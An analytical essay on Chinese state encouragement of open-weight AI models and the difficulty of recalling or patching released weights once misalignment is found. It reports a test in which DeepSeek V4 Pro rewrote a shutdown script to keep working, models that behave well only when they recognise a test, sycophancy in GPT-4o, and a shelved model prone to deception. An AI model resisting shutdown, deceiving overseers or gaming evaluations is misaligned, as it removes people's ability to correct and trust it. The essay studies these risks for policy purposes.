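# Chinese state support for open-weight AI models and the recall of misaligned ones

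## Open weights, misalignment and the argument about recall

Several Chinese companies release some of their strongest artificial intelligence models for anyone to download, and the Chinese government encourages this. In a speech in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness". Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for security and controllability in that speech, and that Beijing has not settled how to balance these goals with openness. They conflict in at least one respect, because a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. If the model later turns out to have a serious fault, the copies have it too. It is unclear how much official support adds to this problem, whether the benefits of openness outweigh it, and whether similar models would have spread anyway.

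### Weights, hosted models and derivatives

A large language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers in those operations that the developer's software adjusts gradually during training to improve the outputs. The resulting file of weights contains nearly everything the model can do, including any unwanted behavior it has learned. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion weights.

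Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission. The computing power needed varies widely between models. Webster puts the cost of hardware for running the most capable open models at full capacity in the millions of dollars, while *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese models with around a billion parameters that fit on a smartphone.

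Most people use a hosted model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), while the provider keeps the weights on its own servers. The provider can therefore watch how people use the model, cut off an abusive customer, swap in a corrected version overnight or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) counts each of these powers as lost over any copy that somebody has downloaded. The provider can also run guardrails, which are filters and monitors that check what goes into the model and what comes out, but these do not come with the weights. DeepSeek makes the same point in a risk policy of December 2026, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

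An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Chinese officials and companies usually call such models "open source", but the two differ. A programmer can read the source code of ordinary open-source software, find the faulty line and change it, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run, study and change the model but cannot rebuild it from the beginning.

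Four Chinese model families come up throughout the debate:

- DeepSeek comes from a Hangzhou startup of the same name, which grew out of a hedge fund. Its R1 model of January 2025 made Chinese open weights famous, and its V4 series followed in 2026.
- Qwen, from the cloud-computing arm of Alibaba, is the broadest family. In September 2025 it overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.
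- Kimi is the work of Moonshot AI, a startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent, and is strongest at writing code and using software tools.
- GLM comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, a company spun out of Tsinghua University that counts state entities among its investors.

Meinhardt and colleagues list the MIT licence for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, the similar Apache 2.0 licence for Qwen3, and, for Kimi K2, a modified MIT licence that requires attribution from very large commercial users. These licences allow a company that downloads one of the models to alter it and pass it on.

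Many developers modify open-weight models, usually by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, such as legal documents or conversations in a minority language. Others merge two models, or compress one so that it runs on cheaper machines. The resulting models, called derivatives, can carry traits from more than one original model. DeepSeek, for instance, trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's reasoning, a technique called distillation, and published those as well. By September 2025, 63 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. A fault in a popular Chinese model may therefore also exist in many other models, under other names, made by people the original developer has never heard of.

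### Three cases

For the purposes of recall, misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue ends or behave in ways that its developers did not intend. Ability alone is not misalignment, and DeepSeek's policy, as Liu reports it, distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. Bengio and colleagues define the term more broadly, as a conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. The choice of definition often makes no difference, but it is decisive in one of the three cases below.

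In one kind of test, a model works on a computer that holds a script for shutting it down. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the script and carried on working in 40 percent of the relevant test cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but did not control it, and Concordia AI urges caution about the results because the model often recognised that it was being tested. A model might behave this way without anything like a survival instinct, because it has learned to finish its task no matter what and treats a shutdown as an obstacle. Whatever the cause, no developer wants this behaviour, and it is misalignment by any definition.

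If a person asks a model for help breaking into a company's network and the model helps, this is misuse, because the harmful purpose belongs to the person. Concordia AI found that the same DeepSeek model can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, though it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The distinction between misuse and misalignment is not always clear, since a model that was trained to refuse but is persuaded to help has also failed its developer, but it matters a great deal for recall. An attacker who has a helpful copy will keep it and ignore every patch. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers does not want it to tamper with shutdown scripts, and would probably install a fix if it heard of one and had the resources to do so. Correcting misalignment may therefore require less coercion than stopping misuse.

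Most writing on open weights concerns misuse, and its conclusions do not automatically apply to misalignment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from Concordia AI and Z.ai, omits loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down an AI system, from its list of risks that open release makes worse. The stated reason is that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights aggravates this risk. DeepSeek, by contrast, names loss of control among the four risks it tests models for before publishing them.

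The third case is a refusal. A Chinese model may decline to answer when asked what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, as DeepSeek did in the small trial reported in Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025). Such refusals are intended. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to restrictions in Chinese law, which companies implement partly through filters on their hosted services and partly in training. Censorship introduced in training remains in the weights when they are released. The study cites research that found DeepSeek-R1's censorship across languages and found that it passed to models distilled from it.

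Chinese models' refusals also extend beyond a few forbidden dates. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that differences in technology or market cannot fully explain it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models refused 42 percent of anti-government requests even when these had little to do with collective action. The models were also much more likely to refuse when a user wanted help mobilising people, including for lawful, peaceful activity in support of the government.

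By the developer's standard, a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen is aligned. A user in Berlin or Taipei may reasonably call it faulty, while the Chinese government may call a foreign derivative faulty because it does discuss Tiananmen. The power to correct every copy would therefore serve whoever held it. If DeepSeek could remotely repair how every downloaded model behaves around shutdown scripts, Chinese authorities could tell it to tighten the political refusals in the same way. The inability to change downloaded copies is worrying when a model malfunctions, but it gives foreign users some protection against tighter censorship. Defining misalignment by what developers intended does not settle the dispute over censorship, but it does separate censorship from malfunction, which is the main concern in the argument about recall.

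### The argument

The case against official support for open weights has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Official support leads Chinese companies to publish more models, or stronger ones, than they otherwise would.
2. Neither the developer nor any government can recall published weights or reliably patch them.
3. Some serious misalignment will come to light only after publication.
4. Official support therefore reduces the ability to correct misaligned models.

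The premise that the state supports open-weight models is a causal claim, so official statements of approval are not enough to establish it. It requires that companies released some models they would have kept on their own servers, or never built, if the state had been indifferent. Meinhardt and colleagues credit the government with a substantial role in the growth of open-weight development, but not the only one, and they think DeepSeek achieved its early success with little or no direct state help. Support could also be read more broadly to include tolerance. Webster points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. If so, the state has at least tolerated each release.

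*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares recall for two models from the American company OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. After outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but existing copies would go on working. Open models therefore cannot be reliably recalled. Any developer can publish a corrected version, and many users may switch to it, but as Tse and colleagues observe, an update works only where people downstream choose to adopt it.

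The claim that serious faults will surface late is a forecast. The GPT-4o episode is a mild example, since the trouble came to light after release. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect worse cases. It has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass. Late faults can also arise without concealment, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Such a fault first appears in a derivative, after the original model is published, so no test of the original would have shown it.

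If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it concerns only the ability to correct models. It does not establish whether official support does more harm than good, or how much of that ability is lost. The loss depends roughly on three quantities multiplied together: how many releases the support adds, how likely each is to have a serious fault that surfaces late, and how much better the correction would have gone had the model stayed hosted. If any of these is close to zero, so is the loss. The last is easy to overestimate, because a hosted model gets corrected only if its provider notices the problem and is willing to act.

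### Two objections

One reply is that publishing weights makes models easier to correct, because many more people can look for faults and fix them. Users of a hosted model see only its answers (black-box access), while people with the weights can also inspect the model's internal activity, alter it and see what changes (white-box access). Some research on why models behave as they do requires this. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading edge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research aims, also lists ease of study as a benefit of open weights. Someone who finds a fault can repair their own copy without waiting for the developer, which matters if the developer is slow, bankrupt or under orders.

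Nobody can recall the copies, but the objection is that this does not necessarily reduce the ability to correct faults overall. Correcting a fault also involves noticing it and working out a repair, and openness may speed up both even while it makes the repair harder to distribute. Bengio and colleagues say that having more people examine a model makes it more likely, but not certain, that somebody finds a harmful flaw. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how often outsiders have found and fixed serious misalignment in open models, and whether anyone used the fixes.

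The other reply is that comparable models would spread anyway. OpenAI, Meta and the French company Mistral publish weights too. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year, and capabilities can also spread through theft, distillation or independent discovery. On this view, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists or would soon exist without it. If Beijing withdrew its support and a developer in Paris or California published an equally capable model six months later, the withdrawal would have achieved little beyond a six-month delay.

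The objection is simple to apply to misuse, since an attacker hardly cares which company made the model. It is harder to apply to misalignment, because two equally capable models can have quite different faults, depending on how their developers trained them. The substitute might behave better or worse than the Chinese original. Applying the objection would therefore require knowing whether the substitute is likely to share the fault, and whether it would be a download or a hosted service that its provider could still correct.

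## How the Chinese state encourages open releases, and how much difference it makes

The argument about recall assumes that official support leads Chinese companies to publish more models, or stronger ones. Chinese officials often praise open models, but funding that depends on publishing weights is much harder to find, and special legal treatment for open models is recent.

### Praise, money and legal relief

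Chinese officials were praising open source before large language models existed. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 national AI plan, where it meant sharing software and technical advances in general. Officials still use it in that broad sense, but now apply it to open weights too. In October 2023, the foreign ministry included open-source AI in its proposals for global AI governance. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an implicit contrast with American export controls and closed models. In March 2025, weeks after DeepSeek-R1's release, China's top economic planning body said it wanted to develop a system of open-source models, according to *On China's open source AI trajectory*, an Interconnects newsletter essay from later that year.

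The central government's most specific commitments are in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI+" plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August. The plan is mostly about getting AI into every industry, but one item promises to support open-source AI communities, encourage the pooling and opening of models, tools and datasets, and set up ways of evaluating and rewarding contributions. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions toward students' course credit and the recognition of faculty achievements, which gives a doctoral student or a professor a reason to publish. Alibaba and DeepSeek have much less to gain from the item, which doesn't require companies to release weights or specify any payment for doing so. A separate item promises more public money for AI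 in general, without requiring openness.

Later statements are shorter. The March 2026 *Report on the work of the government*, in which the Chinese government presents its annual priorities to the legislature, has one sentence on the subject. In it, the government promises support for open-source AI communities and a "vibrant open-source ecosystem". The report gives sums for many other programmes, such as 200 billion yuan for upgrading industrial equipment, but none for this one. A plan for AI in manufacturing, which CSET has translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, has a similar goal of a globally leading open-source ecosystem.

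Xi (2026) gave the most prominent endorsement in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Its concrete offers were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, regional cooperation centres, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these pays a company to publish a model, but the speech may still have mattered as a signal. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called the commitment to open source notable because many people had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep releasing their models. Schaefer also expected stricter rules on releases. Xi also called for measures against loss of control, but Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found it unclear whether China's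 leaders worry about misalignment as safety researchers understand it.

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Eight more joined soon afterwards, though the organization had yet to settle its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares WAICO to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, except that it mainly offers access to models instead of loans. But anyone in Laos could download Qwen before WAICO existed, so the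 organization seems more likely to increase the use of Chinese models than the number of releases.

Meinhardt and colleagues find that the state has mostly created favourable conditions for open-weight developers instead of subsidising them directly. Local governments are a partial exception, because some now offer funds specifically to projects that work with open-source communities. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) reports that the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each put millions into open-source AI. Beijing's city plan, as Interconnects translates it, encourages large, "autonomous and controllable" open base models, which others can adapt for their own purposes. It set a target of three to five advanced base models by the end of 2025.

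Far more support is available to AI companies whether or not they release their models openly. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reports that provincial governments also issue computing vouchers covering 20 to 50 percent of the cloud costs of training a model, and mentions no requirement that the recipient publish the result. The state also subsidises customers who use models through an API, which helps hosted models at least as much as downloadable ones. These general subsidies do not give companies a reason to publish their models, but they can still increase the number of open releases, because a startup may use a voucher to train a model it could not otherwise have afforded and then publish it for reasons of its own.

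The state also helps open models find users at home. It bars foreign models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and domestic open models fill the gap, according to the newsletter China Policy. The industry ministry backs the OpenAtom Foundation, a nonprofit that Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others founded in 2020. Government agencies and state companies hesitate to depend on software that a single firm controls, so OpenAtom hosts projects, runs their communities and helps write standards that make the software easier for these buyers to purchase. Public bodies have adopted DeepSeek's models in particular. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a count of at least 72 local government agencies that had installed adapted versions by March 2025. DeepSeek had already published the models they used, so this adoption can have encouraged only later releases.

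Legal relief is the least developed form of support. In June 2025, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute argued for lighter regulation of open-source AI, saying that outside developers find faults and police themselves. The clearest special procedure so far is for exports. In October 2026, DeepSeek and another startup, MiniMax, completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both companies had begun publishing weights long before then.

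### What Beijing gets out of it

Officials have several reasons to like open models, and analysts probably mention the shortage of computing power most often. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent of the computing power of the United States, which put it two years behind. Luong cites estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, although another estimate for China was $98 billion. Open release makes scarce computing power go further. If Alibaba publishes a model, a smaller company can fine-tune it for a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch, and Alibaba can learn from what the smaller company does.

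Chipmakers benefit as well. Most AI developers use Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform, which makes it hard to switch. When a company publishes a model's weights, Huawei and its domestic competitors can tune their chips and software to that model without permission. They need the help, since Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Free models may give China influence in developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". The models can also bring Chinese companies business. Huawei already sells cloud services with DeepSeek built in to customers in South Africa and other African countries, and Webster suggests that people who use Qwen may send more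 work to Chinese cloud companies.

Open weights also offer independence from foreign providers. An American company can cut off access to a hosted model at any time, and using one sends data out of the country. Chinese ministries, banks and military units that hold a model's weights can run it offline and train it further on classified material. Cheung and Wang argue that this is why an authoritarian government can see open weights as good for security. China Policy describes the same concern about GitHub, where programmers around the world share code. Microsoft owns the site, which is subject to American law, so sanctions could one day cut Chinese developers off from updates.

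Some of these aims do not require publication. DeepSeek could give its weights to Huawei under a contract, and a Chinese bank could license a model and run it on its own machines without the weights being public. Publication is more useful for getting outside developers to improve a model and for spreading it abroad before foreign governments can object. Beijing's support for releasing weights worldwide, rather than only within China, therefore depends mostly on those two benefits. That support could weaken if officials came to think that foreign competitors were gaining more from the models than China was.

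A good reason for the state to want open releases is also not evidence that it caused them, since companies might have released their models openly anyway.

### The companies' reasons

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, has said in an interview that DeepSeek-R1 changed the leadership's thinking by showing them that an open model could make the company famous and still bring in some money through its API and other partnerships. Li added that a Chinese company had little choice in the American market, where "people just don't accept your API", as Cheung and Wang report. An American bank that would never send its data to a server in Beijing may be willing to run GLM on its own hardware. Z.ai has state investors, so one might expect official encouragement to have been decisive there if it was anywhere, but Li credits a competitor's success.

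Moonshot was also sceptical of open weights at first. In March 2024 its founder, Yang Zhilin, thought closed models would win because they attract talent and capital, and said that open release made sense mainly for companies that were behind. By August 2025 Moonshot had released Kimi K2 openly, and Yang said the decision was partly belief and partly market strategy. He thought openness brought in customers, such as a startup that wants to train a specialised legal assistant on K2, but did not improve the base model.

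Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for the computing used to train and run AI. Kotasthane and colleagues, who collected these statements from Yang and Tsai, note that Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 percent year on year in the quarter to September 2025.

DeepSeek's reasons are less clearly commercial. Liang said in 2024 that keeping models closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that open source is more about culture than business and earns the company respect. In its risk policy of December 2026, DeepSeek argues that open distribution speeds up research and economic innovation and lets outsiders inspect how models behave, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The explanations companies give in interviews and policy documents may not be their real reasons, and a Chinese founder might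 want to play down government influence when talking to foreigners. But the explanations fit what each company sells, and they differ in ways that would be unlikely if the companies were repeating a shared official line.

Researchers disagree about whether a lack of chips forces companies to publish their models. Webster thinks it contributes, since a company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If others run the model on their own hardware, that burden goes away. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as the main explanation. They point to idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and to the fact that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company, also publishes the most. Alibaba's example is a good argument against a chip shortage as the general cause, but it is weaker evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot, which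 have no large cloud business.

Several companies have kept their best models closed despite the official praise. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not publish its Doubao models. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. In January 2026 Chinese media reported a disagreement inside Alibaba in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and management cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang, who describe the reports, think the disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren. The reports came five months after the State Council published the AI+ plan, and Alibaba's managers evidently still felt free to decide on commercial grounds.

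Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this to competitive pressure from successful open models. Once several good models are free, companies struggle to charge for one that is only slightly better.

### How widely people use the models

Chinese open models were already common outside China by 2025. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of all downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8 percent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Later figures show the lead growing, though they measure different things.

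| Period | Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | Share of all Hugging Face downloads | China 17.1%, US 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Chinese open models' share of use in a study by OpenRouter | From 1.2% to nearly 30% | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| November to December 2025 | Chinese models among the ten most downloaded on Hugging Face | 7 of 10 | Luong |
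| By August 2026 | Total downloads of Qwen models | More than 1 billion | Kotasthane and colleagues |

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Its customers like to switch between models and are probably keener on cheap open ones than the general public. Downloads are also a rough measure, because one company's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a single copy on a cloud service may answer millions of questions. The most downloaded model in Luong's list was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had fine-tuned from a Qwen model, so even a company with a closed flagship helps spread open weights.

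These figures show how many copies a recall would have to reach, but not why the companies published the models. State support may do more to increase use inside China, where public agencies are customers and foreign competitors are absent, than downloads in California or Singapore, where people choose Qwen because it is good and free.

### How much the state added

Meinhardt and colleagues ascribe a substantial but not exclusive role to the state, and part of that role is indirect. The state spent years training engineers and funding AI research, and it supported the construction of computing infrastructure. DeepSeek drew on that pool of talent, but a Chinese company that keeps its models closed could hire the same engineers. This support is therefore a better explanation for the strength of China's models than for companies' decisions to release them openly.

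The order of events also counts against a large role for recent policy. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 in April, and Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 in July. The State Council published the AI+ plan on August 26, so all four leading families were open before the central government's most detailed promise of support. Interconnects suggests that AI was probably a fringe issue for the government until DeepSeek's success, and that companies chose the open strategy themselves to catch up with American competitors. "Fringe" seems too strong, given that the government had a national AI plan in 2017 and began discussing AI+ in 2024. The planning body's statement of March 2025 also came before three of the four releases. R1, however, came out before open models were a prominent central policy.

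Beijing may well have adopted the strategy of open releases after companies had already shown that it worked. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model had attracted wide attention. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and they think the enthusiastic reception abroad persuaded officials that open models could be a tool of influence.

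The rapid growth in Chinese open models does not by itself show that the state played a bigger role, though some people cite it as evidence. State support could produce rapid growth from a low base, but so could a young industry in which everyone copies what works. Luong notes that the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, alongside state funding and policy support, while the American number grew from 213 to 622. The Chinese number rose more than tenfold and the American one less than threefold, but American developers added more models, 409 compared with 305. Open models also already outnumbered closed ones in China in 2023, well before the recent campaign.

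From late 2020, the Chinese government forced its largest technology companies to submit to its control, and few people doubt that it could do the same to AI developers. It could therefore reduce the number of future open releases, but that power does not show that its encouragement has increased the number so far. Neither does its tolerance of open models, since an indifferent state would tolerate them too.

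State encouragement would make the most difference to a company that was undecided. More companies may be undecided in future, because models are getting more expensive to train. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate the cost of a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million, and Schaefer expects such costs to make closed models more tempting. A local grant, a government contract or a hint from a senior official could then sway a decision like the one that divided Alibaba. However, Kotasthane and colleagues predict that China will begin to restrict releases around late 2028, perhaps by delaying publication abroad or limiting access to the strongest models.

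The premise is therefore plausible, but the evidence supports only a modest version of it. The state probably did little to cause the releases that made Chinese open models famous. Since 2025 it has probably led to some additional ones, mainly through local government money, public-sector customers and assurance that publishing is welcome. There is no evidence that any particular flagship model would have stayed closed without that encouragement. The two clearest changes in company policy, at Z.ai and Baidu, have good commercial explanations.

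## What it takes to withdraw or patch a model

A developer that discovers a serious fault in a released model has to diagnose it, stop distributing the faulty version, tell the people who hold it, offer them a replacement and get the old copies out of use. The provider of a hosted model can do nearly all of this alone, but the developer of an open-weight model needs other people's help with several steps and does not know who most of those people are.

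### Withdrawing a hosted model

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, early use had shown staff that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid breaking anything else. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing on Tuesday that all free users had the old version again and that paid users would follow. ChatGPT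 had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had to install anything or know that the model had changed.

Detection was the weak step, because OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably rewarded agreeable answers. OpenAI recognised the fault only after two days of real use. It could do so because it receives usage data and complaints from everyone who uses the model.

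The rollback also depended on having a good version to go back to. If every version of GPT-4o since 2024 had had the fault, OpenAI would have had to train a new one, relying on the system prompt in the meantime, or switch the model off. The longer a fault stays hidden, the more likely it is that the previous version has it too.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using it. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the company was cutting off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around the model's safeguards, so the concern was misuse, not misalignment. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),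 the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, though the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

That patch is a guardrail that leaves Fable's weights unchanged. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a similar classifier or a corrected system prompt, but either would protect only the people who chose to add it.

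A model is easiest to withdraw before release. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its task, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. A company that planned to publish the weights could have cancelled just as easily, because withdrawing an open-weight model differs from withdrawing a hosted one only after the weights go online.

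### Two models that Microsoft took down

Microsoft researchers in Beijing posted WizardLM-2 in April 2024. Microsoft's policies required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The team had skipped a required test for toxic output. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, it blamed its unfamiliarity with a new release process. Microsoft deleted the model within hours. By then, several people had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

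Other companies also had the model. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* describes how OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, put WizardLM-2 online just as Microsoft was withdrawing it. OctoAI kept it and ran its own toxicity tests. Ten days after the withdrawal, a programmer, ethanc8 (2024), published a list of copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, with a warning that nobody had checked whether they matched the originals, and asked anyone with more on a hard disk to upload them. At least one company was still serving WizardLM-2 to customers in November 2026, about 31 months after the withdrawal, according to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*. No company has offered it on OpenRouter since 18 November, more likely because of low demand than because of anything Microsoft did. Anyone who wants to run it privately can use a re-uploaded copy such as Hugging Face's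 *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, which comes with instructions.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had missed a test, not because it had found a fault, so the people who kept copies had little reason to delete them. The case is good evidence of how fast copies spread, but weaker evidence of what people would do if a developer warned them that a model was dangerous.

In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, which turns a written script into a long conversation between lifelike voices. Ten days later it deleted the code and the weights of the large version. Microsoft (2025) explained that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, so this was again a case of misuse. It said at first that the code would stay offline until it was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". This condition was hard to meet because a user had already saved the code and weights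 and reposted both on the day of the deletion, with a notice on PyPI (2025), the main site for sharing Python software. Unofficial code for training the model further was available two days later.

VibeVoice has since spread in several forms. One copy on Hugging Face duplicates someone else's re-upload. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice CoreAI* is a compressed version of the large model for Apple computers, which its maker ran on a laptop chip. AEmotion Studio offers the whole family in one place as *VibeVoice*, with the deleted code restored, and notes that all of it remains under Microsoft's MIT licence.

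Copyright would be the obvious way to remove copies of a model, but the MIT licence permits redistribution and has no clause that lets the owner recall copies. The permissions in Apache 2.0 are explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. A developer can release its next version under stricter terms, but this does not affect people who already have the old one. Microsoft would probably have had a weak case if it had pursued the people who mirrored VibeVoice.

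There is no well-known case of a Chinese company withdrawing a major open-weight model because of a fault. If DeepSeek tried to withdraw R1, others would already have copies. A volunteer's Hugging Face account, *backups*, holds the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, a video model from Alibaba and part of VibeVoice. DeepSeek had not withdrawn R1, so the volunteer presumably saved it as a precaution.

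### Finding faults and reaching the people who hold copies

DeepSeek also hosts its own models, so it can learn about some faults the same way OpenAI does. It would probably notice if V4 flattered people too much. It is less likely to notice how V4 behaves on a hospital's server, with different instructions and tools and none of DeepSeek's guardrails. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) say that current detection relies on tests before release and on developers' monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is weaker for open models because people can use and modify them unobserved. The study also warns that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

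The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning scale with six levels, from 0 to 5. Isolated incidents in real use count as level 2, and a consistent pattern across different deployments counts as level 3. A hosted provider can look for such a pattern in its own logs. But with an open-weight model, the first incident might be in the records of a bank in Jakarta and the second in those of a factory in Ohio, and neither company has much reason to tell DeepSeek, let alone the other. The fault could look like unrelated glitches for a long time.

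Once a developer knows about a fault, it can easily stop distributing the model. DeepSeek could delete the files from Hugging Face, and from ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese equivalent, in an afternoon. Warning people who have already downloaded the model is much harder. Most open-weight downloads need no registration, so the developer has no list of addresses. Unlike a web browser, a file of weights includes no program that checks for updates, and a machine without an internet connection could not receive a warning even if it did.

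*Silent Brothers*, a SentinelLABS study of who runs open models, scanned the internet for 293 days for machines running Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own hardware. It found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. The true number must be much higher, because Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes that setting, and the scan could find only machines where the owner had. Roughly a third of the machines were on the largest cloud companies' servers, and another third were on telecom and home networks. For 16 to 19 percent, depending on the method, the study could not classify the network. It concludes that no central action could turn these machines off.

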